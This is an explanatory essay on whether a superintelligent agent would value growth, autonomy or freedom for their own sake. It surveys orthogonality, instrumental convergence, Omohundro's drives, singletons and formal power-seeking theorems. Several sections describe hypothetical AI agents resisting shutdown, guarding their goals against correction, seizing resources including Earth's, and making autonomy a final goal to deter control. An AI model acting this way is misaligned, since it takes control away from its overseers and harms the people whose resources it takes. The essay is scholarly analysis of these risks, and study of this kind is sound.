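# Would a single superintelligent agent want growth, autonomy or freedom for their own sake?

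## What is being asked, and of what kind of agent

A superintelligent agent is a hypothetical AI system that pursues goals and far surpasses any human at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Since the late 2000s, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about what such an agent would want. Many of them expect it to gather resources, resist interference and keep its options open, because these things help with almost any project. A separate question is whether the agent would care about growth, autonomy or freedom for their own sake, as people care about pleasure or friendship, and would still want them when they were no longer useful.

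Two imaginary agents show the difference. Each starts from Earth and fills the galaxy with self-copying machines. The paperclip maker, a standard example in this field, wants as many paperclips as possible and builds the machines to mine metal. The expander values the growth itself and has no further use for the machines. An observer could watch them for millions of years without telling them apart, because both copy their machines as fast as they can and guard what they hold. The paperclip maker puts off making most of its paperclips because building capacity first lets it make more in the end. When nothing is left within reach to take, it turns its own machines into paperclips, which the expander would count as a loss. The difference would show much earlier if a trader offered a large stock of paperclips in exchange for half the machines. The paperclip maker might accept, but the expander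 would refuse.

Whether an agent wants growth as a means or as an end matters for predicting or influencing it. A change of circumstances can remove the agent's reason to grow if growth is a means to something else, but an agent that wants growth for its own sake keeps that reason until something changes the agent itself.

### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal, sometimes called a terminal goal, is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives fun and delicious food as everyday examples of terminal goals. Its example of an instrumental goal is making plastic, which people do because plastic is useful, not because they love making it.

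Philosophers have an older term for nearly the same thing, intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* explains as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". That entry is about what is valuable, though, while the question about AI is about what motivates an agent. An agent could value growth for its own sake and be mistaken to do so.

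The two kinds of goal are easy to confuse because very different final goals can call for the same means. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi, one that wants to fill the universe with diamond, and one that wants to keep a reward button pressed. All three have a use for factories, but none needs to like them. Similarly, a robot fetching coffee has reason to dodge a truck even if it has no fear of death, because it can't deliver the coffee if the truck destroys it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with human-like motives often seem to place some final value on their own survival, but that engineers could design an artificial agent that places none on it.

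An agent can also value something both for its own sake and for what it brings. Levi Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, describes a cyclist who values a bicycle because it wins races and also admires it for its own sake because of the shape that makes it fast. An AI system might value its own growth in both ways.

### Four questions that separate them

Nobody can read an agent's final goals off its behaviour in a single situation, but behaviour across several situations gives evidence. Four questions are useful:

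- Does the agent stop when more growth no longer serves anything else?
- Would it trade growth away for something else?
- Would it accept replacement by a successor that serves its other goals better?
- Would it shut down once it had finished its task?

Four times yes suggests that growth, survival and independence are means for this agent. A no is weaker evidence than it looks.

Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it repeatedly checks that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the agent gives up nothing to get resources and no other action has a higher expected value, it will keep acquiring resources and checking forever. Similarly, an agent that cares only about one small region of space could still use the rest of the cosmos to build defences for that region and computers to work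 out how best to use it. So endless growth does not show that an agent values growth for its own sake. The question is whether it would still want growth that no longer served any other goal, and for a very capable agent with easy access to resources, that condition may almost never hold.

An agent's willingness to trade something away doesn't show that it wants that thing only as a means, because agents trade final goals too. A person who loves both music and her friends will miss a concert to visit a friend in hospital. The cases differ in what the agent wants in return. The paperclip maker will give up useless machines for nothing, and useful ones for anything that yields slightly more paperclips, while the expander wants something in return even for machines that would never have produced anything. Restraint is also hard to interpret, because an agent's conduct reflects all its goals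 together, and one that grows only modestly may still care about growth. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

How an agent responds to being replaced shows whether its goals are about itself. Bostrom argues that software agents, which can copy themselves and switch bodies, need not care much about preserving one particular body or program, so long as something carries their goals forward. The paperclip maker would give way to a better paperclip maker that it trusted. An agent that values growth wherever it occurs would accept a successor that expands more and reject one that expands less, whatever its other merits. An agent that values *its own* growth or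 independence would reject both.

Tenen gives two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, some philosophers hold that a pleasure is good for its own sake, yet that an exactly similar pleasure could replace it without loss. Second, a thing can be irreplaceable even if it matters only as a means. A woman who loses a ring her partner got from a grandmother may care about it only for her partner's sake, and still no other ring will do.

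An agent's response to shutdown can show whether it values its own existence only if its task has an end. A robot told to deliver coffee has no further reason to avoid being hit by a truck once it has done so. If self-sacrifice had been the best way to deliver the coffee, a robot without a survival instinct might have sacrificed itself more readily than a human would. An agent that wants to calculate the decimals of pi indefinitely never finishes, so its refusal to shut down doesn't show whether it values its own existence.

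Tenen's account explains why no test of this kind can be decisive. He thinks the difference between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it for the sake of other things lies in the agent's reasons. In the second case, the agent takes up certain reasons *because* it wants the thing to contribute to those other things. Two agents could act alike in every situation tried so far and still have different reasons. It therefore helps to vary the situation, and above all to look at cases where growth no longer serves the agent's other goals.

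### Utility functions

Much of the theory represents an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose there are three outcomes: the machines end as paperclips, the machines go on multiplying, or nobody builds any machines. The paperclip maker's numbers might be 1, 0 and 0, and the expander's 0, 1 and 0. When the result of a plan is uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds the results. A plan with a 70 per cent chance of paperclips and a 30 per cent chance of no machines therefore has an expected utility of 0.7 for the paperclip maker and 0 for the expander. An agent that always picks the plan with the highest total is an expected-utility maximizer. Christian Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that this description fits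 any ranking of outcomes, so it leaves the agent's final goals entirely open. Machines that go on multiplying score 0 for the paperclip maker. Their value to it is purely "instrumental", which here means that it builds them only because they raise the probability of an outcome that scores 1. Tarsney assumes that his agents maximize expected utility, but he calls this a substantive assumption and doubts the argument that enough optimization would turn any agent into such a maximizer.

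### Expansion, autonomy and freedom

An agent could have growth, autonomy or freedom as a final goal without having the other two as final goals. Growth here means gaining resources, reach or capability with no point at which the agent has enough. Autonomy is the absence of outside control over the agent's actions, though some writers mean something stronger, the power to choose one's own final goals. Freedom, as distinct from both, is best understood as the range of options open to the agent.

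An agent can expand without autonomy, like a loyal machine that colonizes the galaxy on its owners' instructions, or have autonomy without expanding, like a system that takes orders from nobody and stays on one small moon running one calculation. Freedom can also conflict with expansion. An agent that valued open options would hesitate to commit a galaxy's worth of matter to one kind of machine, since little else could then be done with it. Thorstad reports a related argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that an agent inclined to preserve its options might have reason not to disempower humanity, because disempowering humanity would leave it fewer other agents to interact with.

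Bostrom expects nearly every capable agent to have a reason to protect its final goals against change, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. An agent that valued autonomy in the stronger sense, choosing its own final goals, would have at least one reason to leave them open instead.

The theoretical literature treats growth, autonomy and freedom mostly as means to other ends. Tarsney lists goals that other authors have proposed as useful for a very wide range of ends, including survival, resources, information, cognitive improvement and keeping one's options open. He thinks that many if not all of them come under the heading of power. An agent that keeps its options open because they may be useful has no attachment to an option it knows it will never use. The argument from usefulness does not settle whether any AI system would develop such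 an attachment.

### A single agent and a singleton

A single agent is a separate idea from a singleton, though the phrase "single agent" can suggest an agent with the world to itself. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrows the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

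A superintelligent machine that nothing could threaten or thwart would be a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom uses "agency" broadly enough that all advanced cultures would together count as a singleton if they came to accept the same values. A moral code that everyone follows because its followers favour one another might also count. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with separate goals, as a liberal state does. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lay within reach of Earth, because it might be unable to control them.

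A single agent may therefore have rivals of similar strength, in which case it is not a singleton, and a singleton may be a world republic of ten billion voters rather than a single agent. Bostrom later used the term "superintelligent singleton" for a single superintelligent agent that is also a singleton because it has no significant rivals. Many claims about limitless expansion are about this case. A singleton has autonomy by definition, in the sense that nobody else controls it, but it may or may not care about autonomy. It also need not want growth. In his earlier paper, Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as the tendency to expand their own powers.

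### Three readings of "likely"

The claim that a superintelligent agent would likely want growth for its own sake could mean that this goal is common among possible minds, among the minds people would build, or among the minds that survive. Evidence about one of these groups may be useless for judging another.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom pictures a space of all possible minds in which humanity forms one small, tight cluster, with even Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill close together. Growth for its own sake is one of endlessly many goals a mind in this space could have. How common it is depends on how one counts, and there is no obvious way to count. Tarsney deals with this by drawing utility functions at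 random, with no outcome favoured in advance, to model total ignorance about what an agent wants. He says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

Developers do not draw minds at random either. Bostrom accepts that one can sometimes predict an agent's goals from who builds it and what they want it to do, or from the human brain it was modelled on. He also says that the orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible, not what is easy in practice. In 2012 he thought that a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build into an AI than anything like human values. Thorstad replies to worries of this sort that a system which learns from text on nearly all areas of human knowledge is unlikely to end up with so crude a goal. Both claims are about the minds people would build, so a survey of possible minds would not support either one.

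If some AI systems last and spread after they are built while others disappear, the survivors may not be representative of what developers made. Bostrom would not be surprised if an alien shaped by evolution cared about food, injury and offspring, but he sees no need for an artificial mind to care about any of these. This difference would be smaller for artificial minds that had themselves survived a long competition.

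Much of the disagreement about whether an advanced AI would want to grow comes from confusing these populations. Showing that a superintelligence could be content to count sand refutes the claim that intelligence by itself brings a love of growth, but it doesn't show what companies will make. Someone who finds no ambition in today's AI systems has learned something about what companies make, but little about which systems would survive a thousand years of competition.

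Bostrom's definition of the instrumental convergence thesis contains a similar slide. It starts from the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the two claims, using his bank example to show that an agent may not do what would help it. He also objects to proofs that count how many rearrangements of an agent's values would favour avoiding shutdown. Even if most of them would, an agent whose actual values favour shutdown will still shut down, because it acts on the values it has.

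## The paperclip maximizer: expansion as a means

The case for expecting a paperclip maker to expand rests on two claims that Bostrom combined in 2012: that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, however pointless, and that more resources would help it achieve almost any goal. If both are true, an agent could spread across galaxies without valuing growth for its own sake.

### Any goal at any level of intelligence

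Bostrom doesn't count good judgement about which ends are worth having as part of intelligence. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but Bostrom's argument requires only that such a man could plan brilliantly. Bostrom similarly argues that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might plan superbly and still be unable to understand them.

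Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal. A system also hardly has a goal unless the goal is connected to its decisions, and making that connection may take some processing power. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower one. He argues that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, with two exceptions. The first is goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient. The second is goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. Read strictly, the first exception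 also rules out an agent that wants ever more intelligence for its own sake. But Armstrong excludes such goals because some of them conflict with being intelligent, and wanting more intelligence doesn't.

Armstrong's defence moves from imaginary agents to ones that people might build. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent. No computer could run AIXI, but in theory it works equally well whatever the reward is for. Armstrong then imagines giving such an agent the job of designing an AI that could exist in the real world and would pursue some goal, such as making paperclips. If the designer could succeed, such an AI is possible, even though the designer itself is not. Anyone who says that no efficient paperclip maker could exist must therefore also say that none could be produced by any designer, any course of training, or a human society with a million years to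 work on the problem.

Armstrong thinks that people who could build a human-level AI at all could give it any goal that some human has had, and humans have had goals as different as those of saints and serial killers. Instrumental goals widen the range, because people do many things for the sake of something else, and many would do almost anything at gunpoint. Armstrong suggests building a similar threat into the AI. A simple subroutine would check whether the chosen goal was advancing and punish the rest of the system if it wasn't. He adds that the rest of the system would soon adopt the goal as its own, so the subroutine could be removed, but he claims this only for minds that resemble human ones in the relevant way. If he is right, growth that began as a means could become a final goal in such a mind.

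Armstrong admits that the thesis is most open to challenge for superhuman AI, because the process of building one might steer it towards certain goals. Some writers expect this, and Armstrong cites an argument, which goes back to the philosopher Alan Gewirth, that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all others. He replies that designers who wanted a different goal would do everything they could to stop the AI drifting away from it, and their efforts would have to fail every time for the drift to be universal. He also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions. A human-level AI that wanted paperclips could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and pick the best, so together they would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maker. Armstrong thinks these arguments make it very unlikely that all superintelligences would end up with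 the same few goals, but he finds them weaker against the more modest claim that some kinds of goal would be out of reach.

Armstrong's arguments, like Bostrom's, are about what can exist, not what people will build. They give no reason to expect a paperclip maker rather than an agent that wants growth for its own sake, since both are equally possible.

### Whether a love of growth would make an agent more capable

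Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that an agent that pursues paperclips is possible. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be complicated, inefficient or twisted in any way, and that the only difficulty it faces is the difficulty of making paperclips. The strong form bears more directly on whether growth would become a final goal.

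The article imagines aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that wants paperclips without being paid faces the same problem, and according to the strong form it can solve it at least as well as people can. The strong form allows that human engineers may find some goals much harder to instil and test than others.

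A paperclip maker has no need to enjoy growth as long as it can see what growth is good for. Arbital makes a similar argument about curiosity. If research into electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maker will know this and do the research, so it won't fall behind a more curious agent just because it cares only about paperclips. If agents did work better when they loved growth, the strong form would be false, and the most capable agents might tend to have growth as a final goal.

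The AI researcher Paul Christiano was less sure. In the article's discussion, he suggested that systems that simply want to reproduce and extend their influence might have a basic advantage. He pictured a powerful mind containing many processes, some better at multiplying themselves than at serving the mind's overall goal. Keeping those in check would take constant effort. A mind with simple values might be able to put less effort into this and let its own character shift under competitive pressure.

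Christiano offered this as one of several possibilities, and thought it more important that nobody really understood such systems. He also guessed that a small handicap would do limited harm. In his toy model, two projects whose productivity varies at random by a factor of about two race to take over the world. A project that is 5 per cent less productive still wins about 48 per cent of the time, though the handicap matters more in a longer race. His suggestion exposes a gap in the case for growth as only a means, because the paperclip maker's understanding of what growth is good for would not by itself keep its internal processes under control. But it is a guess about how large minds work, and he gave no example of one that works that way.

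### Omohundro's chess robot

The idea that agents with different goals would want the same means is older than Bostrom's paper. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives". He defined these as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's main example is a robot that only wants to win at chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on the paper, he says that the robot would resist being turned off, because a robot that is off plays no chess. It would also try to improve itself, since a better algorithm helps in every later game. But a careless change to its software could alter its goals, and then it would play badly, or not at all, for the rest of its existence. So before changing anything, it would want to understand how it works and state clearly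 what its goals are. Omohundro expects it to write them down as a utility function and guard that function closely.

Omohundro supports the last step with a standard result in economics: an agent whose choices do not fit any utility function can lose resources and get nothing in return. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy without ending up better off. Rivals have an incentive to find and exploit such mistakes. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove even those that no rival has noticed, if doing so takes few enough resources.

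*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of his argument, gives two reasons for doubt. Working out the expected utility of every action takes too much computing, so real agents can only approximate the ideal and get only part of the benefit. Becoming a maximizer is also dangerous, because a maximizer sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that started with a looser mixture of values might reasonably fear losing some of them for good, and decide to stay as it was. Bostrom makes the related point that an agent may have little reason to remove its inconsistencies if it expects nobody to exploit them. If these points are right, some intelligent agents would never become the single-minded maximizers of the paperclip story.

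Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extends the chess robot's reasoning to space. The robot would like money for chess books and tutors, and more computing power, and nothing in its goal forbids robbing banks or breaking into computers to get them. It benefits from acquiring resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from using them. Most resources are in space, so it has reason to explore space and to reach each region first. It also has reason to spread copies of itself far apart, so that no single accident destroys them all.

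The robot would still value space and copies of itself only as means to its goal. Omohundro also thought that designers could counter the drives by including concern for others in the utility function, and that laws and enforcement would help. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and sometimes resists. He notes that most people have good reason to fill out a tax return, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. The philosopher Nick Land, by contrast, thought the drives were an intelligence's only real ends.

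### Five means and their exceptions

Bostrom lists five things that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek: their own survival, the preservation of their goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He gives exceptions to each, which popular versions of the argument often leave out.

Survival is useful to an agent whose goal extends into the future, because it can usually do more for the goal if it still exists. An agent that cares only about the next minute has little reason to survive beyond it.

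Goal preservation has more exceptions. Bostrom mentions four circumstances in which an agent might change its own final goals:

- Others can see its goals and would trust it more if it had different ones. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that partners will deal with it.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It already has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
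- Part of its utility function costs more to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

Omohundro also describes cases in which a system might change its goals under pressure. One that has run out of money might let a marketer pay it to start promoting his products. One that has lost a war might accept new goals that keep some of the old ones, since the alternative is destruction. He also credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might give itself a final goal of taking revenge at any cost, and let others see it, to deter attacks. An agent that at first wanted autonomy only as a means could make it a final goal for a similar reason. If it made itself value resistance to outside control above everything else, and could prove that it had, others might decide not to try to control it. This works only if there are others to deter and they can read the agent's goals. Whether an agent might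 also revise its final goals on reflection is a separate dispute.

Better thinking leads to better decisions, but it has drawbacks. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. By contrast, an agent would place a very high value on becoming more intelligent if it had fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it liked.

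An agent with better technology can get more of what it wants from the same materials. It still has to weigh that gain against the effort and resources needed to develop the technology and learn to use it. Which technology counts as better also depends on the agent. Mechanical looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who fought them had good reason to, because the looms threatened to make their skills worthless.

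More resources are useful once an agent has the technology to turn them into what it wants. An agent without that technology may do better to spend what it has than to invest it in getting more. An agent that arrives late may find that others have already taken everything within reach.

### An agent without rivals

Bostrom's boldest claims about expansion concern the superintelligent singleton, which has no significant rivals. People accumulate far more than they need to live on, largely because they want status, mates, friends and influence. Without these social motives, a singleton might seem to need only enough computing power to run its own mind and a pleasant virtual world.

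Bostrom calls this conclusion "entirely unwarranted". A superintelligence with mature technology could use extra matter and energy to think faster, last longer, create new lives, or build backups and defences. These projects could easily use more than one planet's resources. Getting more would also become easier. Once the agent could build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself from material it finds, it could gradually colonize much of the observable universe by launching just one. Since this would take so little effort, even a marginal benefit might justify it.

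Bostrom writes that, from outside, this would look like a sphere of machinery growing around the home planet at some fraction of the speed of light. The growth would eventually stop, because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate and all the remaining matter would end up too far away for the probes ever to reach. Resource acquisition is therefore "unlimited" only in the sense that the agent sets no limit on it.

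Even a singleton might decline to develop some technologies. It might have no use for them, or value the future too little to spend resources on them now. One of its final goals might forbid them, or it might have promised not to develop them. A world government might avoid weapons or tools that would help rebels, in case it became unstable. A singleton would also have no need to develop a technology before somebody else did. Rivals make the reasoning much harder, and Bostrom says that nobody fully understands how the possible existence of other superintelligences would change it.

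By his argument, a singleton therefore has more opportunity to expand than other agents, and fewer reasons to hold back. It would still value the resources only for what it wants to do with them.

### Which goals call for endless expansion

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible always has a use for another tonne of metal. Some other goals have an upper limit. An agent that wants just one paperclip has no use for a second, except as a spare in case something is wrong with the first.

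The difference between wanting expansion as a means and wanting it for its own sake shows when expansion is risky. Suppose an agent wants one paperclip and has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting it if it stays at home. Taking over more territory would let it build better factories and check its work more carefully, which would raise its chance to 99.99 per cent. But the attempt carries a 1 per cent risk of losing everything. Its overall chance would then be 0.99 × 0.9999, or about 98.99 per cent, lower than if it stayed at home, so it doesn't expand.

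Now suppose the agent values paperclips, and each one is worth as much to it as the last. It can make one paperclip if it stays at home and a million if it expands. Its chance of success is the same as before, so staying at home gives it an expected 0.999 paperclips, while expanding gives it about 989,900. It therefore expands, and it would still do so unless the chance of losing everything rose to about 999,999 in a million.

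| Choice | Overall chance of success | Value to an agent that wants one paperclip | Value to an agent that counts paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Expand, with a 1% risk of losing everything | 98.99% | 0.9899 | about 989,900 |
| Expand, with a 0.01% risk of losing everything | 99.98% | 0.9998 | about 999,800 |

The last row shows the problem with relying on limited goals. If the risk from expanding falls to one in ten thousand, expansion raises the first agent's chance of success from 99.9 to about 99.98 per cent, so it expands too. It would do so at any risk below about 0.09 per cent. Bostrom's agent that wants 32 paperclips and never stops checking them is an extreme case, in which expansion has no downside.

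A limit on the goal still makes the agent more cautious. Once its chance of success has reached 99.99 per cent, a further step that would raise it to 99.999 per cent is worth taking only if the risk is below about 0.009 per cent. Each tenfold cut in the chance of failure also cuts the risk it will accept by a factor of ten. It may keep growing indefinitely, but it will not risk what it has in a war it could lose. How reassuring this is depends on who could stop the agent. A singleton might expand at almost no risk, whatever its goal. If humans could still defeat the agent, a limited goal could be enough to keep it from expanding, provided that it was safe without expanding. If it expected them to switch it off before it had finished, expansion might be the safer choice.

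The paperclip maximizer expands because it seeks even the smallest increase in its chance of success. An agent built to accept any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of success would have no need to improve on 99.9 per cent. But it would also have no reason to avoid a nearly riskless expansion, since that plan would meet the threshold too.

Discounting the future also restrains expansion, but Bostrom argues that it would not make an agent stop launching probes. Suppose an agent values a paperclip next year 1 per cent less than a paperclip now. Over thousands of years, this discount reduces the present value of almost anything to nearly nothing. But it reduces the value of the resources a later probe uses by the same factor as the value of the benefits. So if launching a probe is worthwhile today, launching a similar one in 100 million years is worthwhile too.

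Whether a probe is worth launching depends on the delay between using resources on it and getting resources back. If a probe takes 40 years to reach the next star and yields resources on arrival, an agent that discounts the future by about 1% a year needs to get back about 1.5 times what it used. An agent that discounted by half every year would need about a trillion times as much as it used, which a whole planetary system might still provide. A probe can therefore cross a galaxy by hopping from star to star without any single delay becoming too long.

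At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, however, the agent would not send a probe to another galaxy. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so even at the speed of light the probe would take about 2.5 million years to arrive. The agent would multiply the value of everything there by a decimal with more than 10,000 zeros before its first nonzero digit, so it would rather have one more paperclip now. An agent that wanted growth for its own sake would also stop at this gap if it discounted the future at the same rate.

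## An agent with randomly chosen goals: what the proofs show

Omohundro and Bostrom argued largely from examples, so a sceptic could suspect that they had picked goals for which resources happen to be useful. Several researchers have since tried to settle the question mathematically. They describe a simplified world, leave the agent's final goal open or draw it at random, and work out what the agent would do if it pursued that goal perfectly. Under some assumptions, an agent with a random goal is certain to choose the more powerful position, but under others it is no more likely to do so than if it tossed a coin.

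### Resources in a place the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) wrote *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to answer the suggestion that a powerful AI with no interest in people would leave them alone. Their imaginary world consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. At the end, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. The agent knows exactly what every action will do, and it follows a plan with the highest possible total.

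The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. It acts in such a region only for the sake of other regions. Suppose people live in one, and the agent could cover it with solar panels, which take energy to build but later return more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this a "cheap lunch". They prove that adding a cheap lunch never lowers the agent's score, as long as the rest of its plan leaves the starting resources free. They also prove that if the region's resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.

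An agent that cares a little about the region may also take resources from it. If the gap between the region's best and worst states is worth five points to the agent, and the region's resources would bring more than five extra points elsewhere, then every best plan takes some of them. The theorem guarantees nothing about an agent that has 5,000 points at stake in the region and only 50 to gain elsewhere.

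A toy example shows that a region may not be safe even if the agent cares about it. Each region is a row of bits, which are 0, 1 or burnt out. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which ruins that bit for good, and it uses a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but values them more in some regions than in others. If it places no value on 1s in one region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. If it does value 1s there, it sets some of the bits to 1 and burns others, until at most one 0 is left. Either way, inhabitants who liked their old pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it.

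Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that richer resources elsewhere would not protect the Earth. An agent might find it easier to run solar panels in the asteroid belt and still take Earth's resources, unless taking them used up more than it gained. The agent would trade with people only as long as trade gained it more resources than force would.

These conclusions depend on how much the agent must use up to get more resources, which the theorems do not establish. The model also leaves out uncertainty and places the agent outside the world it acts on. To represent the agent's death, for example, the modeller has to add a special rule under which certain states leave the agent with no effective actions. The theorems also don't show how common it is for a goal to favour taking resources, because they assume the agent could use them.

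### Why most random goals favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines how common such goals are using a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The model has a set of states, each with a reward, and a set of actions. An action taken in one state leads to other states with fixed probabilities, whatever happened earlier. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

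In the simplest case, an agent can either stay on or let people shut it down. Shutdown leads to one permanent outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. Suppose the agent cares only about which permanent outcome it reaches, and its goal is set by drawing a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has a one-in-four chance of being the best, so staying on is best for three quarters of the goals. If staying on led to 999 outcomes, it would be best for 999 goals in 1,000.

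Counting arrangements gives the same fraction without assuming independent draws. Any four different values, say 10, 7, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. This three-to-one ratio holds for every set of four different values, even if someone believes that an agent which prefers shutdown is likely.

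Turner and colleagues apply this kind of counting to much more complicated worlds. Suppose the futures open to an agent on one path include a copy of those on another, once the states are relabelled. Then, under certain conditions, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the path with more options as favour the other. For a small example with the same four lasting outcomes as the case above, this result showed only that at least half of the arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised the figure to at least three quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They suggest that in the game Pac-Man, perhaps only one goal in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

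These figures assume a patient agent. If the agent has to pass through a corridor to reach the three outcomes but cares only about the next step, it compares the corridor with shutdown. It then prefers the corridor under half of all random goals and shutdown under the other half.

Turner and colleagues also define power itself, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure for a state s is:

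POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E(V(s, γ) − R(s))

R(s) is the reward for the state the agent is already in, and V(s, γ) is the highest total reward it can expect from there. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and E takes the mean over many possible reward functions.

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down collects the same reward r at every step, which adds up to 10r. Subtracting the present r leaves 9r, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives r again. The mean of r is 1/2, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in the better of two states has a POWER of 2/3, and with three to choose from the POWER is 3/4. More options give more POWER because the best of several random draws tends to be higher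 than a single draw.

The result depends on which reward functions are averaged. If all of them rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore count rearrangements instead of relying on one distribution. Their theorems are about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to extend them to the policies that real systems learn.

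### Three biases, but none towards power as such

Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also draws goals at random, but he finds much less convergence. He imagines an ideally rational superintelligence called Sia and assumes we know nothing about its desires. Sia might want to calculate digits of pi or to put the Nike symbol on the moon. Each way the world might turn out has a number, its utility to Sia, and Sia maximizes expected utility.

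Gallow makes three assumptions about these numbers. On average, every possible world has the same number. Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. Learning the numbers for some worlds doesn't help predict the numbers for others.

Gallow also counts Sia's own choice as part of the world. A world where Sia seizes a power station and then calculates a million digits of pi is different from one where it calculates them without seizing the station, and Sia may prefer either. He argues that a real agent might dislike interrupting its calculations to take humanity's atoms apart, and that a model shouldn't rule this out in advance.

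Given these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one act as the other when we compare any two acts in a one-off decision. For example, it is as likely to prefer seizing the power station as leaving it alone. Gallow notes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to make it because he values the time it would take more. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be slower if it stopped to collect resources.

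With more options, or with decisions in several stages, some choices become more likely than others. Gallow finds three biases.

Sia is somewhat more likely to prefer acts that leave less to chance. Suppose that the numbers for all worlds come from the same bell curve, and that Sia can choose one act with a certain result or either of two gambles, each with two equally likely results. The value of a gamble is the average of two random numbers, so it tends to be close to the middle, while the certain act is more often very good or very bad. The certain act is the best of the three about 37 per cent of the time, against about 32 per cent for each gamble. Even if each gamble had very many equally likely results, the certain act would be best only about half the time. Gallow doubts that this bias favours any of the means on Bostrom's list. For example, Sia can't easily foresee what it would do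 with a better mind, so improving itself may leave more to chance.

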